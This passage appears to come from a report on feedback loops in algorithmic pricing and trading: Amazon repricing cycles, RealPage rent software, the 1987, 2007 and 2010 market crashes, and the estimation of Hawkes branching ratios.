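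Musolff illustrates this with two sellers who have no costs and take turns setting a price in whole dollars. The cheaper seller makes all the sales, selling 20 − p units at price p. One seller always undercuts the other by $1. The other does the same, unless this would mean charging $4 or less, in which case it resets to $16. The lower of the two prices therefore falls from $15 to $5 in steps of $1. It stays at $5 for one more turn, when the second seller resets, and returns to $15 when the first seller undercuts the new price. The lower price averages $9.58, close to the $10 that a monopolist would charge, and the sellers together earn nearly 90% of a monopolist's profit.

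In the Amazon data, many cycles lasted about a day. Merchants made almost all the resets in these cycles between 1 and 9 a.m. Chicago time, mostly around 4 a.m., when a high price loses them few sales. For the median product, the price range within a day-long cycle was about 25% of the average price, compared with 11% for cycles of other lengths. Some cycles were much smaller and faster. The price of one running shoe, sold by both Amazon and an outside merchant, moved up and down by 10 cents about every 100 minutes. At the average price in that cycle, the outside merchant's profit margin was 35%, even though the two sellers offered identical shoes.

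A cost shock shared by all sellers can't explain prices that fall in many small steps and jump back every night. The resets are deliberate, since merchants choose the rule and its limits from a menu. It is harder to establish whether the resets lead rivals to raise their prices too, because merchants may reset mostly where competition is already strong.

Musolff solved this problem by using the fact that the repricing company's system sometimes missed scheduled resets when it was busy. On days when a reset went through, the merchant's own price was 7.7% higher than on days when it failed, and rivals' prices averaged 1.2% higher. Failures depended mainly on how busy the system was with unrelated products, so changes in demand or cost are unlikely to explain the difference. The lasting effect was larger, and in markets with fewer than six serious competitors, adopting a resetting rule eventually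 raised both rivals' prices and market prices by 11.4%.

Cycles were still fairly rare, even among products with at least one merchant who used a repricing tool. This is partly because Musolff counted a cycle only if the price fell in at least seven steps and the pattern occurred at least four times in a row. Competition can also prevent cycles, because when several merchants undercut the lowest price, they keep responding to one another instead of following a reset upward. In Musolff's model, a cycle needs one merchant who resets and one who only undercuts. Two resetting merchants can't sustain a cycle, and they end up charging no more than their costs.

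The cycles are not performative prediction in the strict sense, because these rules neither forecast anything nor refit themselves. Merchants' choice of rules is closer, since in Musolff's model merchants switch to whichever rule earns most against the rules now in use, much as Brock and Hommes's farmers choose between forecasts. Undercutting is profitable while most rivals leave their prices alone, but once it is common, resetting becomes more profitable, and prices can end up higher than before anyone used the software. A study of only the first few years could therefore find that repricing tools lower prices and miss the later increase. In price records for 10,000 of Amazon's best-selling products, both price wars and cycles became much more common after 2013, when Amazon began sending repricing companies automatic notices.

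*Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) concludes that algorithms that learn both prices and advertising bids can benefit consumers as well as sellers when shoppers find it hard to search.

### The $23.7 million book

A resetting rule has a minimum and a maximum, so its cycles can't grow without limit. *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (Eisen, 2011) describes two sellers whose rules had no effective maximum. A researcher in Eisen's laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Amazon listed used copies from $35.54 and two new copies, the cheaper of which cost $1,730,045.91.

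Eisen checked the page repeatedly and worked out the rules. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of a seller called bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each daily round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 = 1.2684.

Prices that grow by 26.8% a day double about every three days. The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on April 18. The next day profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then dropped to $134.97. At the same growth rate, bordeebook's price would take 51 days to reach its peak again.

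Each rule seems reasonable alone. Charging 0.9983 times a rival's price slightly undercuts the rival. Eisen's preferred explanation for the other rule is that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if an order came in, so it needed to charge more than profnath. But when one multiplier is 0.9983, prices grow if the other is above 1.0017. The multipliers are the only nonzero entries in a reflexivity matrix for the two sellers, so the spectral radius is the square root of their product. Here the radius is 1.126, above the threshold of one.

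If a smaller markup had brought the product of the multipliers below one, both prices would have shrunk toward zero, because zero is the only price that satisfies both rules. Neither rule used information from outside the pair, such as the price of a used copy. A price cap would have stopped the growth, and a minimum based on the seller's costs would have stopped a collapse.

This is self-fulfilling feedback, since a higher price from either seller led to a higher price from the other. The price ratios repeated to several decimal places for a week, so changes in cost or demand are an unlikely explanation. Each seller presumably chose its rule deliberately, but it is hard to see why either would have wanted the result. The algorithms were not forecasting or learning, so the episode shows only that simple pricing rules can produce runaway prices. It is also a single case that a customer happened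 to notice, so we cannot infer from it how often such spirals occur.

### Rent-setting software

The researchers in the German study could not tell whether competing stations used the same software. This matters because a common supplier, unlike independent algorithms, can combine its clients' private data and recommend prices that take account of how each client's price affects the others. In the two-seller pricing example, a common supplier could recommend the price that maximizes the sellers' combined payoff, and the sellers would not have to learn to retaliate or even watch each other's prices.

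A shared supplier does not necessarily do either of these things. Many Amazon merchants use the same repricing companies, but according to The Sling, a competition policy publication, there is no obvious sharing of competitively sensitive information among the merchants. The companies' software responds mainly to rivals' public prices, although some of the companies advertise that it helps merchants avoid price wars.

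The best-known dispute over a common supplier concerns RealPage, whose software recommends rents to American landlords. Landlords began adopting such software around 2005. Calder-Wang and Kim report that RealPage and a competitor, Rainmaker, were the main suppliers until RealPage bought Rainmaker's product in 2017. They put RealPage's current market share at more than 80%. The White House's Council of Economic Advisers estimated in *The Cost of Anticompetitive Pricing Algorithms in Rental Housing* (2024) that landlords used a RealPage algorithm for nearly one in four apartments in multifamily buildings.

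Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, combined hand-collected records of which management companies had adopted pricing software with data on rents and occupancy from 2005 to 2019. Buildings that used the software charged lower rents in downturns and higher rents in recoveries. The researchers then tested whether users of the same software set rents independently or as if they were maximizing their combined profit, and the data fit combined profit maximization better. They estimate that this raised the rent on 4.2 million apartments by an average of $25 a month each, or about $1.3 billion a year in total.

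The test relies on the difference between one building raising its rent and all buildings doing so. The council's *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) gives estimates from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. If a typical building raises its rent by 1%, it loses 4.79% of its demand, largely to other buildings. If every building raises its rent by 1%, demand falls by only 1.93%, so landlords who act together can charge more.

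Researchers can't observe a landlord's costs directly, but each theory of how landlords set rents implies a different cost for the same rent. If a landlord prices a building independently, the standard formula for the most profitable price implies that a rent of $1,500 reflects a cost of about $1,187 for an additional tenant. If landlords price all buildings in the market jointly, the implied cost is about $723. Researchers can check which theory's implied costs are more plausible, for example by seeing whether they stay the same when only the amount of competition changes. The result depends on a correct estimate of demand.

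The council also calculated how much coordination costs renters. It used Calder-Wang and Kim's demand estimates, so its figures do not independently support theirs. It set out to measure only the harm from coordination and left out any benefit from rents that respond better to market conditions.

This study can separate the supplier's effect from that of algorithms in general better than the German study could. Before 2017, some competing landlords used the same software while others used different software, and the evidence of joint pricing concerns those who shared a supplier. But a shared supplier could provide information as well as coordination. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026), in *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, point out that pooled information can change rents even if each landlord still maximizes its own profit. For example, a landlord who learns from others'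 data that demand is rising may charge more without any agreement to do so.

Vacancies are also ambiguous evidence of coordination. An earlier version of *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals* found that during recoveries, rents were higher and occupancy was lower in markets where more landlords used algorithms. Landlords who jointly held back apartments would produce this pattern. But a PYMNTS article based on work by Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol explains that a landlord acting alone may also leave an apartment empty for a while, because renting it now gives up the chance of a higher rent later. The article also suggests why the estimated effect of coordination is only $25 a month. When most buildings are nearly full, a tenant who objects to a higher rent has few other places to go, so landlords already face little competition and gain less by coordinating.

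A common cost shock is unlikely to explain a difference between landlords who share software and those who don't, unless the software spread fastest where costs were rising. Changes in demand are harder to rule out, since better forecasts would make rents follow demand more closely. Performative feedback could also contribute if the software refits its forecasts to rents that its own recommendations produced. Calder-Wang and Kim's records cover adoption, rents and occupancy, so they can't show whether this happened. To find out, researchers would need the software's forecasts and a record of when it was retrained.

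Clark and Ershov note that tenants and others filed more than 20 lawsuits against RealPage in 2022 and 2023. The plaintiffs argued that landlords had used its software to coordinate rents. American courts treat straightforward price-fixing between competitors as illegal in itself, whether or not it did harm. For other arrangements they apply the *rule of reason*, under which plaintiffs must also show harm to competition. *Algorithmic Pricing, Rising Rents, and the Future of Antitrust Law* (2026) reports that the court in the RealPage case acknowledged horizontal coordination on pricing but applied the rule of reason. The court noted that landlords had joined at different times, had not communicated directly and had not handed over pricing entirely to the algorithm. It also noted that there was no means of enforcement and that algorithmic pricing was new. Under the rule of reason, it matters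 legally as well as economically whether higher rents came from coordination or from better forecasts.

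## Reconstructions of three trading crises

Margins at the German gas stations rose over about a year, but trading programs can move prices within hours or even seconds. In October 1987, August 2007 and May 2010, many firms traded the same securities by rule at the same time, and each round of trades triggered the next. Investigators reconstructed the three episodes from trading records and simulations.

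### October 1987

Pension funds that had made large gains in the bull market of the 1980s wanted protection against a fall. They could have bought put options, which give the right to sell at a set price, but these were expensive. MacKenzie and Bamford's *Counterperformativity* traces the alternative to the economist Hayne Leland, who realized in 1976 that investors could get nearly the same protection by trading as the Black-Scholes formula prescribed. This technique, called portfolio insurance, means selling shares as their price falls and buying them back as it rises. With the $100 share from the earlier example, an investor who wanted to guarantee a price of $100 for three months would hold 57 shares for every 100 insured and keep the rest of the money in safe assets. If the price dropped to $90 the next day, the investor would have to sell 38 of those shares, leaving 19.

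The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which President Reagan set up after the October 1987 crash, estimated that $60–90 billion of shares were under portfolio insurance, more than four times the amount at the start of that year. A typical insurer's model required selling more than 20% of a portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. Most insurers sold futures on the S&P 500 index instead of shares, because futures were faster and cheaper to trade. They believed the futures market could quickly absorb very large sales with little effect on the price.

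The danger depended on how wrong that belief was. If insurers cover $60 billion of shares and sell 2% of them for each 1% fall in the market, a 1% fall leads to $1.2 billion of sales. If every $2.4 billion of sales lowers the market by another 1%, each fall causes a further fall half as large, and an initial drop of 5% grows to 10% (5 + 2.5 + 1.25 and so on). Under the same formula, that initial drop would grow to only 5.7% with $15 billion insured, and to 20% with $90 billion.

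The first fall had ordinary causes. On Wednesday, October 14, the government announced a trade deficit about $1.5 billion larger than markets had expected, and members of Congress proposed ending tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Share prices fell, and the insurers began to sell. By Friday's close the market was down about 10%, so their models required sales of at least $12 billion, but they had sold futures on only about $3.6 billion of stock. Other traders understood that the insurers had more to sell, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices afterward.

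On Monday, October 19, the insurers sold $4 billion of futures, more than 40% of the volume excluding the exchange's floor traders. Three insurers also sold nearly $2 billion of shares. The selling spread from futures to shares through *index arbitrage*, in which traders buy whichever of the two is cheaper and sell the other. Arbitrageurs bought futures and sold $1.7 billion of shares. After about 2 p.m., delays in the New York Stock Exchange's order system made this trade unreliable and many arbitrageurs stopped, so the futures market lost some of its few buyers. Futures prices then fell so far below share prices that shares looked expensive, and potential buyers took the gap as a sign of further falls. By the close, the Dow had lost more than a fifth, and the futures had fallen even further.

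The Task Force estimated that the insurers' formulas required $20–30 billion of sales over these few days, and the insurers had still made only a small fraction of them. On Tuesday, after an early recovery, the futures fell 27% between 10 a.m. and 12:15 p.m. The Chicago Mercantile Exchange then suspended futures trading, which cut most of the insurers off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in 45 minutes. When the exchange reopened just after 1 p.m., the insurers resumed selling and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The Dow began rising again around 2 p.m., as a series of large companies announced share buybacks. The Federal Reserve had also promised that morning to keep the financial system supplied with money.

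The rise during the suspension and the fall after it are good evidence that the insurers' sales were pushing prices down. They are not conclusive, because the suspension also removed the alarming futures price from traders' screens.

In *The Big Bad Wolf and the Rational Market*, MacKenzie (2004) examined the crash as a possible case of counterperformativity, in which using a model makes the market less like the model's description of it. When many investors acted on the Black-Scholes formula at once, their sales helped produce a fall that was all but impossible under the formula's assumptions. MacKenzie and Bamford explain that traders call this position a *gamma trap*. Gamma is the rate at which the required holding changes with the price, and it averages 3.8 shares per dollar in the example above. Leland recalled that, on the day of the crash, his firm's futures trader warned his bosses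 that making all the required sales would send prices to zero.

MacKenzie and Bamford add that, even in retrospect, it is hard to be certain how much portfolio insurance contributed. The US futures regulator, the CFTC (1988), thought it contributed little. It argued that a spiral between insurers and arbitrageurs could explain at most a brief realignment of futures and share prices, and that this realignment was a result of a change in the market's equilibrium level, not its cause.

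Other sellers and other markets also played a part. London's market had fallen 10% by midday on Monday, before New York opened. One group of mutual funds sold about $800 million of shares in New York that day as its customers withdrew their money. The insurers sold roughly $6 billion, only about 15% of the $41 billion traded in shares and futures. But that total includes trades by dealers who bought and resold within the day, so the percentage understates the insurers' importance.

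Kyle and Obizhaeva (2012) compared the 1987 crash with a theory that predicts how far sales of a given size should move prices. Prices fell about as much as the theory predicted, so the sales were big enough to account for the crash. This weakens the CFTC's case but can't rule out other causes. In 1929 prices fell by less than predicted, and Kyle and Obizhaeva suggest that slower selling and less closely connected markets made that crash milder.

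### August 2007

The hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 kept their strategies secret, whereas portfolio insurers had followed a published theory and other traders could anticipate their sales. These hedge funds were mostly *market-neutral*, meaning that they bought some shares and sold an equal value of others short, so that a general rise or fall in the market should not affect them. During the week of August 6, several of the most successful funds had record losses. Goldman Sachs's chief financial officer spoke of "25-standard deviation moves, several days in a row".

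Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, had no access to the funds' positions, so they simulated a simple strategy of the same general kind. Each day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and sells short those that did better. If N shares had returns R₁ to R_N yesterday, with an average of R̄, today's position in share i is

wᵢ = −(Rᵢ − R̄)/N.

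For example, if three shares returned 4%, 1% and −2%, their average return is 1%, so the strategy sells the first short, leaves the second alone and buys an equal value of the third. It profits if prices partly reverse, as they often do, and loses if they keep moving the same way. A large fund that sells off its portfolio in a hurry will push prices the same way for hours or days. A sudden heavy loss in the simulation can therefore reveal forced selling even when the seller is unknown.

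Khandani and Lo applied the strategy to all US common stocks priced between $5 and $2,000, about 3,600 companies in 2007. In its basic form, each dollar of capital supports one dollar of purchases and one dollar of short sales. At 8:1 leverage, a dollar of capital supports four dollars of each, which multiplies every gain and loss by four.

| Date | Return, basic form | Return at 8:1 leverage |
|---|---|---|
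| Tuesday, August 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday, August 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday, August 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
| Friday, August 10 | +5.92% | +23.67% |

The basic form of the strategy lost 6.85% over three days, or 7.6 standard deviations based on the strategy's volatility in 2006. The overall stock market can't explain the loss, because the S&P 500 rose on both Tuesday and Wednesday.

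To explain the losses, Khandani and Lo propose that the owner of at least one large market-neutral portfolio sold it off quickly, perhaps to raise cash after losing money on subprime mortgages. The shares it sold fell in price, and the shares it bought back to close its short positions rose. Other funds with similar portfolios then lost money, and their lenders and their own risk limits required them to reduce their positions. They made the same trades as the first seller, which caused further losses. The funds were responding to their own losses and borrowing, so this loop did not require any forecast of share prices to change.

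Funds that never spoke to one another could easily have held similar portfolios. They searched the same historical data for patterns that predict returns, and many used the same few commercial programs to measure risk. The funds could lose money even if the patterns were right. Khandani and Lo imagine a popular strategy of buying shares with odd identification numbers and shorting those with even ones. If one large fund had to abandon the strategy quickly, every other fund using it would lose money.

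The rebound is the best evidence for this explanation. If the sellers had been acting on bad news about the companies, prices should have stayed where the selling left them. Khandani and Lo can't say whether the selling had ended by Thursday evening or new investors had begun buying the underpriced stocks. Either way, the recovery came too late for many funds. If we compound the simulated daily returns, including a 2% gain on Monday, a fund that stayed at 8:1 leverage all week would have lost about 5.5%, while one that halved its positions after Thursday's close would have lost about 15%.

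In a 2011 sequel with the same main title, Khandani and Lo used the prices of individual trades to look for when the selling began. They identified one burst on August 1, between 10:45 and 11:30 a.m., and another on August 6, from the opening until 1 p.m. From August 8, firms that normally stood ready to buy and sell also withdrew capital, so the remaining sales moved prices further. The sequel cites press reports that a Highbridge fund had lost 18% that month by August 8, and that a Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30% in a week.

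Khandani and Lo stress that all their evidence is indirect. The simulation is strong evidence that forced selling hit portfolios of this kind, but it can't show who sold first or why.

### May 6, 2010

US share prices were already falling on the afternoon of May 6, 2010, amid worries about Greek government debt. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started an automated program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. According to a joint report published that fall by the two US market regulators, the program set its pace only by trading volume, aiming to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume whatever the price.

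High-frequency traders, whose software buys and sells rapidly and avoids holding large positions, bought many of the first contracts. They soon began reselling them, often to one another. In the 14 seconds from 2:45:13 p.m., they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. These trades added to the volume, so the program sold faster.

Suppose the program counts all trades, including its own, and traders resell each contract it sells five times. Each contract then adds six to the volume, so the program sells another 0.09 × 6, or 0.54, contracts in the next minute. Over time, the reselling would about double the program's total sales. Sales would grow without limit only if traders resold each contract more than ten times.

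At 2:45:28 p.m. the exchange's computers paused futures trading for five seconds because the waiting orders would have caused too steep a drop. When trading resumed, the futures price steadied and then recovered. Some individual shares kept falling for several more minutes, and a few briefly traded for one cent.

The regulators said the program played a leading role in the crash. The exchange objected that the program's sales made up less than 9% of the volume while it ran, and that more than half of them came as prices were recovering. The regulators' own figures support the second point, since the program sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause and the remaining 40,000 after it. Those later sales weren't enough to keep prices down once buyers had returned.

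In 2017 Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and two colleagues reported, from records of every trade, that the high-frequency traders did not change how they traded when prices fell. The crash therefore did not require their programs to malfunction. The traders held small positions on ordinary days too, which works well when other buyers soon follow but badly when a very large seller arrives. US prosecutors charged a London trader, Navinder Sarao, with placing large sell orders that he meant to cancel, including on the day of the crash. He pleaded guilty in 2016, but how much his orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

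Kyle and Obizhaeva found that prices fell further in this and another flash crash than would be expected from the size of the sales, and then recovered. They suggest that selling quickly increases the temporary effect on prices. If so, the program might have done much less damage had it sold the same number of contracts over a whole day.

### Comparing the three loops

In 1987 and 2007, falling prices or growing losses led to sales that lowered prices further, so the feedback was self-fulfilling. In 2010, the program's sales raised trading volume and higher volume led to more sales, a loop that could run without anyone predicting a lower price.

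| | October 1987 | August 2007 | May 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What led to more sales | Falling share prices | Losses and limits on borrowing | Rising trading volume |
| Time from first sales to turning point | Five trading days | About a week | 13 minutes |
| Similarity of the firms | Nearly the same formula | Similar portfolios, chosen separately | One large seller; many traders who all kept positions small |
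| What outsiders could see beforehand | The selling rule and roughly how much money followed it | Falling returns, but not rivals' positions | Orders and volume, but not the seller's plan |

The feedback in 2007 changed sign when funds were forced to close their positions. On ordinary days, a fund that buys yesterday's losers and sells yesterday's winners makes price movements smaller. When its losses reach a limit and it must close those positions, it sells the losers and buys back the winners, which makes the movements larger. A firm that measured the effect of such funds in a calm month would conclude that they stabilized the market.

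Better information about the coming sales would not necessarily have helped. Khandani and Lo mention *sunshine trading*, in which a seller announces a large sale in advance so that buyers know it is not a response to bad news. But in 1987 many traders knew roughly what the insurers had to sell, and some used this to sell first. An announcement helps only if it attracts enough buyers to outweigh the traders who sell before the sale takes place.

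In 2007 the funds had much less information. Khandani and Lo found that since about 2000, the average fund's return in one month had gradually become a better predictor of its return in the next, which is often a sign of holdings that are hard to sell. The trend did not show when a crisis would come. Goldman Sachs's asset managers wrote afterward that it was "not clear that there were any obvious early warning signs". Khandani and Lo assumed in their first paper that some people in the industry knew exactly what had happened, but in the sequel they thought that even the funds directly involved may not have understood the wider situation.

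Trading pauses also had different results. The 1987 suspension lasted 50 minutes, but prices fell again afterward because the insurers still had sales to make and too few buyers had arrived. The 2010 pause lasted five seconds, and prices rose afterward even though the program kept selling. A short pause may be enough when buyers exist and only need a moment to respond. Neither case had a comparison market without a pause, so this explanation is plausible but untested.

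### Fixed models and changing trades

Retraining did not drive the fall in any of these crises. The insurers' formula and the selling program's 9% rule stayed the same throughout, and Khandani and Lo's explanation doesn't require the hedge funds to have refitted their models. The same rules produced different trades because prices, losses and volume changed. The reflexivity matrix measures how far one firm's *fitted model* moves when another firm deploys a new one. If every firm refits once a month, no model moves during a crash that lasts an afternoon, so a market can pass the test for stable retraining and still crash.

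The same mathematics can describe crashes if trades take the place of models. Suppose that for every $1 billion of shares sold in one round, each of n funds has to sell another $0.12 billion in the next. Each round's sales are 0.12n times the previous round's, the same factor as in the market where firms forecast an average price. With eight funds, an initial sale of $1 billion eventually brings total sales to $25 billion. With nine, sales grow by 8% a round until the funds have nothing left to sell, an exchange halts trading or outside buyers step in.

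The 0.12 would be very hard to estimate in advance, because a fund may sell nothing until its losses reach a limit and then sell a great deal. In August 1998, the failing hedge fund Long-Term Capital Management and others were selling bonds and similar assets under pressure. Khandani and Lo ran their simulated share strategy through that month and found no sign of stress. An estimate based on 1998 of how forced selling in bond markets affects share-trading funds would therefore have been about zero. By 2007 more firms were trading both kinds of asset, more money was following similar share strategies, and the funds were probably borrowing more.

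Retraining theory may be more useful for the years before a crash, when firms adapt to results that their rivals' trading has already affected. The Task Force found that portfolio insurance led pension funds to hold more shares during the boom before October 1987, because they expected they could sell quickly if the market fell. Their purchases helped raise prices and increased the amount that the insurers would later have to sell.

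Before 2007, falling profits drove the build-up. The simulated strategy's average daily return, before trading costs, dropped from 1.38% in 1995 to 0.13% in 2007 as competition increased and markets changed. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund needed leverage of almost 9:1 in 2007 to match the return available at 2:1 in 1998. They could not observe how much funds actually borrowed, but a fund that wanted to keep its investors had good reason to borrow more each year. Borrowing more also increased what its rivals would lose if it had to sell, and the fund could have learned very little about that danger from its own record of steady returns.

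## What a firm can learn from its own records

The hedge funds that lost money in August 2007 had detailed records of their own trading, but the losses still surprised them. Such records do contain traces of feedback. Without changing its predictions, a firm can measure how the size of its retraining updates changes, how long prices take to recover from a shock, and how often one trade triggers another. But each of these measures can take an alarming value even in a market without feedback.

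### The size of successive updates

In the price-forecasting example with c = 0.5, the first four updates to the forecast are 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25. Dividing each update by the one before gives 0.5, which is c. The firm can calculate this ratio without knowing the stable forecast. With c = −0.5, the updates are 10, −5, 2.5 and −1.25. The ratio is −0.5, and the updates change direction every round, which suggests self-defeating feedback.

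When several firms retrain together, the ratio of a firm's latest update to its previous one reflects the influence of all of them. In the market where each forecast adds 0.12 to the price, each of eight firms sees a ratio of 0.96, which is a better guide to the market's stability than the firm's own influence of 0.12. A firm that moves only a fraction η of the way to its new fit has to adjust for this, because its ratio is 1 − η(1 − K), where K is the firms' combined influence. At η = 0.5, a ratio of 0.98 implies a K of 0.96. If the model has many parameters, the firm can compare the lengths of successive updates and the angle between them. Early ratios are less reliable in that case, because a disturbance can grow for a few rounds before it fades, as it did in one of Mahrous and Di Pietro's simulated markets.

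Estimation noise causes more trouble. Suppose the right forecast never moves, and each month's fit misses it by an independent error. Each update is then this month's error minus last month's. Updates have the same typical size every month, so the ratio of successive sizes is typically one. Each error enters one update with a plus sign and the next with a minus sign, which gives successive updates a correlation of −0.5. From these two figures alone, a firm might think its market was self-defeating and on the edge of instability.

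In the example with c = 0.5, suppose sampling adds an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.5 to each new forecast. This noise keeps the updates from shrinking below a typical size of about 0.6. The updates of 10, 5, 2.5 and 1.25 stand out from the noise, but the later ones don't, so the measured ratio rises from one half toward one as the market settles.

The correlation is still somewhat informative at that stage. In this example it is −(1 − c)/2, which is −0.5 without feedback, −0.05 at c = 0.9 and −0.75 at c = −0.5. Alternating updates are therefore evidence of a self-defeating loop only if their correlation is clearly below −0.5. With two years of monthly updates, the correlation's standard error is between 0.15 and 0.2, so a firm could hardly tell a market with no feedback from one with c = 0.5.

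A firm can estimate the noise by splitting one month's data at random and fitting the model to each half. If its updates were pure noise, they would be about 0.7 times as large as the typical difference between the two fits. This check can't detect a shock that affected the whole month, because both halves share it. It also can't detect outside trends. If rising costs push the price up by 1 every month, every update is 1 and the ratio of each update to the previous one is also 1, even if forecasts have no effect on the price.

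### Recovery from shocks

After a market has settled, a firm can observe how quickly the market recovers from disturbances. If each round multiplies a displacement by ρ, the displacement shrinks to 37% of its initial size in −1/ln ρ rounds. This time constant is 1.4 rounds at ρ = 0.5, 9.5 at 0.9 and 99.5 at 0.99. The table applies the formula to the market where each forecast adds 0.12 to the price. Its last column assumes an independent shock hits the price every round.

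| Firms | ρ | Time constant (rounds) | Variance of the price, relative to no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.48 | 1.4 | 1.3 |
| 6 | 0.72 | 3.0 | 2.1 |
| 7 | 0.84 | 5.7 | 3.4 |
| 8 | 0.96 | 24.5 | 12.8 |

When the eighth firm enters, recovery takes about four times as long and the price varies almost four times as much. A firm that tracked either figure would have a warning before the ninth firm entered and the market stopped settling.

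A firm with short records can easily miss this warning, because the usual way to estimate ρ, regressing each month's price on the previous month's, then tends to give too low a value. With 24 months of data and a true ρ of 0.9, the estimate averages about 0.75, which implies a time constant of 3.5 months instead of 9.5.

Even with a very long record, a firm can't always tell whether its forecasts affect the price, because outside shocks can also fade slowly. Imagine two markets in which a firm always forecasts last month's price. In one, the price each month is 10 plus 0.9 times the forecast, θ, plus a fresh shock. In the other, forecasts have no effect, and the price is 10 plus 0.9 times last month's price plus a fresh shock, because fuel costs rise and fall gradually. Forecasts and prices have exactly the same statistical properties in both markets, so the firm can't tell from those two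 series which market it is in. If both causes operate, the firm can't tell which is stronger either. Feedback of 0.5 with outside shocks that persist at a rate of 0.9 looks the same as feedback of 0.9 with shocks that persist at 0.5.

The firm needs information from outside these series to separate the two causes. If a storm closed a port for a week and prices are still displaced six months later, something other than the closed port is keeping them there. The firm can also add fuel costs to its regression, but this only corrects for causes it has thought to measure. An alarm that goes off when the data drift would not help, because it doesn't identify what caused the change.

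### Trades that trigger trades

Financial firms also react to one another's trades within seconds, and market data are detailed enough to look for these reactions directly. The usual tool is the Hawkes process, a model introduced in 1971 that seismologists have used to describe earthquakes and their aftershocks. It gives the rate at which events, such as price changes, occur at time t:

λ(t) = μ + n × Σ h(t − tᵢ),

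where the sum runs over all earlier events, at times tᵢ. The background rate μ covers events that come from outside, such as reactions to news. The function h describes how an event's influence fades and has a total area of one. The number n, called the branching ratio, is the average number of further events that each event directly triggers.

If n is 0.8, an outside event triggers 0.8 events on average, which trigger another 0.64, and so on. These add up to 0.8/(1 − 0.8), or 4, triggered events for each outside event, so earlier events triggered four of every five. In general, when n is below one and μ is constant, n is the share of events that earlier events triggered. If n is above one, each generation is on average larger than the last, much as retraining errors grow when the spectral radius exceeds one.

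Filimonov and Sornette (2012), in *Quantifying reflexivity in financial markets*, fitted this model to 24 million changes in the price of a futures contract on the S&P 500. The branching ratio was about 0.3 between 1998 and early 2000, and between 0.7 and 0.8 from 2007. They linked the rise to the growth of algorithmic trading. Heavier trading alone did not explain the rise, because the model did not produce such ratios when they kept the number of price changes per day but randomized their timing.

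They also compared two market falls of similar size in 2010. On April 27, when a rating agency downgraded Greece's debt, the ratio stayed in its usual range. On May 6, the day of the flash crash, it rose from an average of 0.72 to a peak of 0.95. By 2:30 p.m. it was already above the 95th percentile of its usual values, although the trading rate still looked much as it had on April 27. The large selling program that regulators blamed for the crash started at 2:32. The high reading at 2:30 is weaker evidence of an early warning than it sounds, because a new estimate every five minutes gives about 80 a day, and about four of those would be that high on an ordinary day.

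Hardiman, Bercot and Bouchaud (2013), in *Critical reflexivity in financial markets*, studied the same contract and found a ratio close to one throughout 1998–2011. They assumed that an event's influence fades slowly, following a power law, and fitted two months of data at a time. Filimonov and Sornette had assumed that it fades exponentially and used windows of 10 to 30 minutes, which left out slower reactions. To see whether these differences could explain the disagreement, Hardiman and colleagues simulated markets whose ratio was always one but whose traders reacted faster each year. When they fitted an exponential function to 30-minute windows of the simulated data, the estimated ratio was below one and rose over the years, as it had in the real data. On their account, fast reactions became more common while total triggering stayed the same.

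Filimonov and Sornette (2013) replied in *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* that the ratio near one was an artifact. They simulated events that never triggered one another but arrived at different rates in different periods, and the fitted ratio was still close to one. A model with a constant background rate can account for a busy period only by triggering. Hardiman and colleagues had corrected for the usual pattern of activity within a day, but some days are also busier than others.

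Sornette's group has continued to argue against ratios near one. *The endo–exo problem in high frequency financial price fluctuations and rejecting criticality* (Wheatley, Wehrli and Sornette, 2019) attributed false signs of long memory to poor treatment of trends, shocks and shifts. *Scale-, time- and asset-dependence of Hawkes process estimates* (Wehrli, Wheatley and Sornette, 2021) found that the estimated ratio depended little on the length of the window, contrary to earlier reports that it approached one in long windows.

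Other researchers have since found more reasons to distrust the level of the ratio. Lee (2026), in *Event definition and the branching ratio*, examined the feed that combines quotes from all US stock exchanges. Quotes from different exchanges reach the feed with different delays, so it often records one price move as two changes less than a millisecond apart. In heavily traded stocks with a one-cent gap between bid and ask, about half of all recorded changes were brief states between two such changes or quotes that a trade had just used up. The fitted model counted them as triggered, which roughly tripled its estimate of triggering within one second. *Packets, Transactions and Queues* (2026), which studies Chicago Mercantile Exchange data, treats a fitted ratio of exactly one as a sign of changing conditions, a wrong choice of h or a numerical problem, not of a market at the threshold.

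An estimated ratio just below one can also hide a real runaway. *Transient Supercriticality in Hawkes Processes* (Sornette, 2026) simulates markets with a ratio of 0.65 except for one short episode at 1.35. A standard fit, which assumes a constant ratio below one, gave a median estimate of 0.96. That estimate suggests a market always close to the threshold, but the simulated markets were usually far below it and briefly well above. Sornette proposes a method that lets the ratio exceed one for a time and tests this explanation against the alternative of a surge in outside events. When a surge was the true cause, the method wrongly reported a runaway less than 1% of the time. A firm that doesn't know how quickly reactions fade can still use the method to detect that the ratio passed one, but it can't tell by how much from a short record.

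These results make it unwise to treat one minus the estimated ratio as a safety margin. Triggering over a short, fixed period is easier to measure. *Minimax and adaptive inference for branching ratios under long memory* (2026) shows that when influence fades very slowly, a limited record provides much more information about observable time scales than about the total ratio. Lee recommends reporting the triggering within one and ten seconds, because the one-second estimate did not depend on the assumed background rate and the ten-second estimate hardly did. A firm could track these estimates over time.

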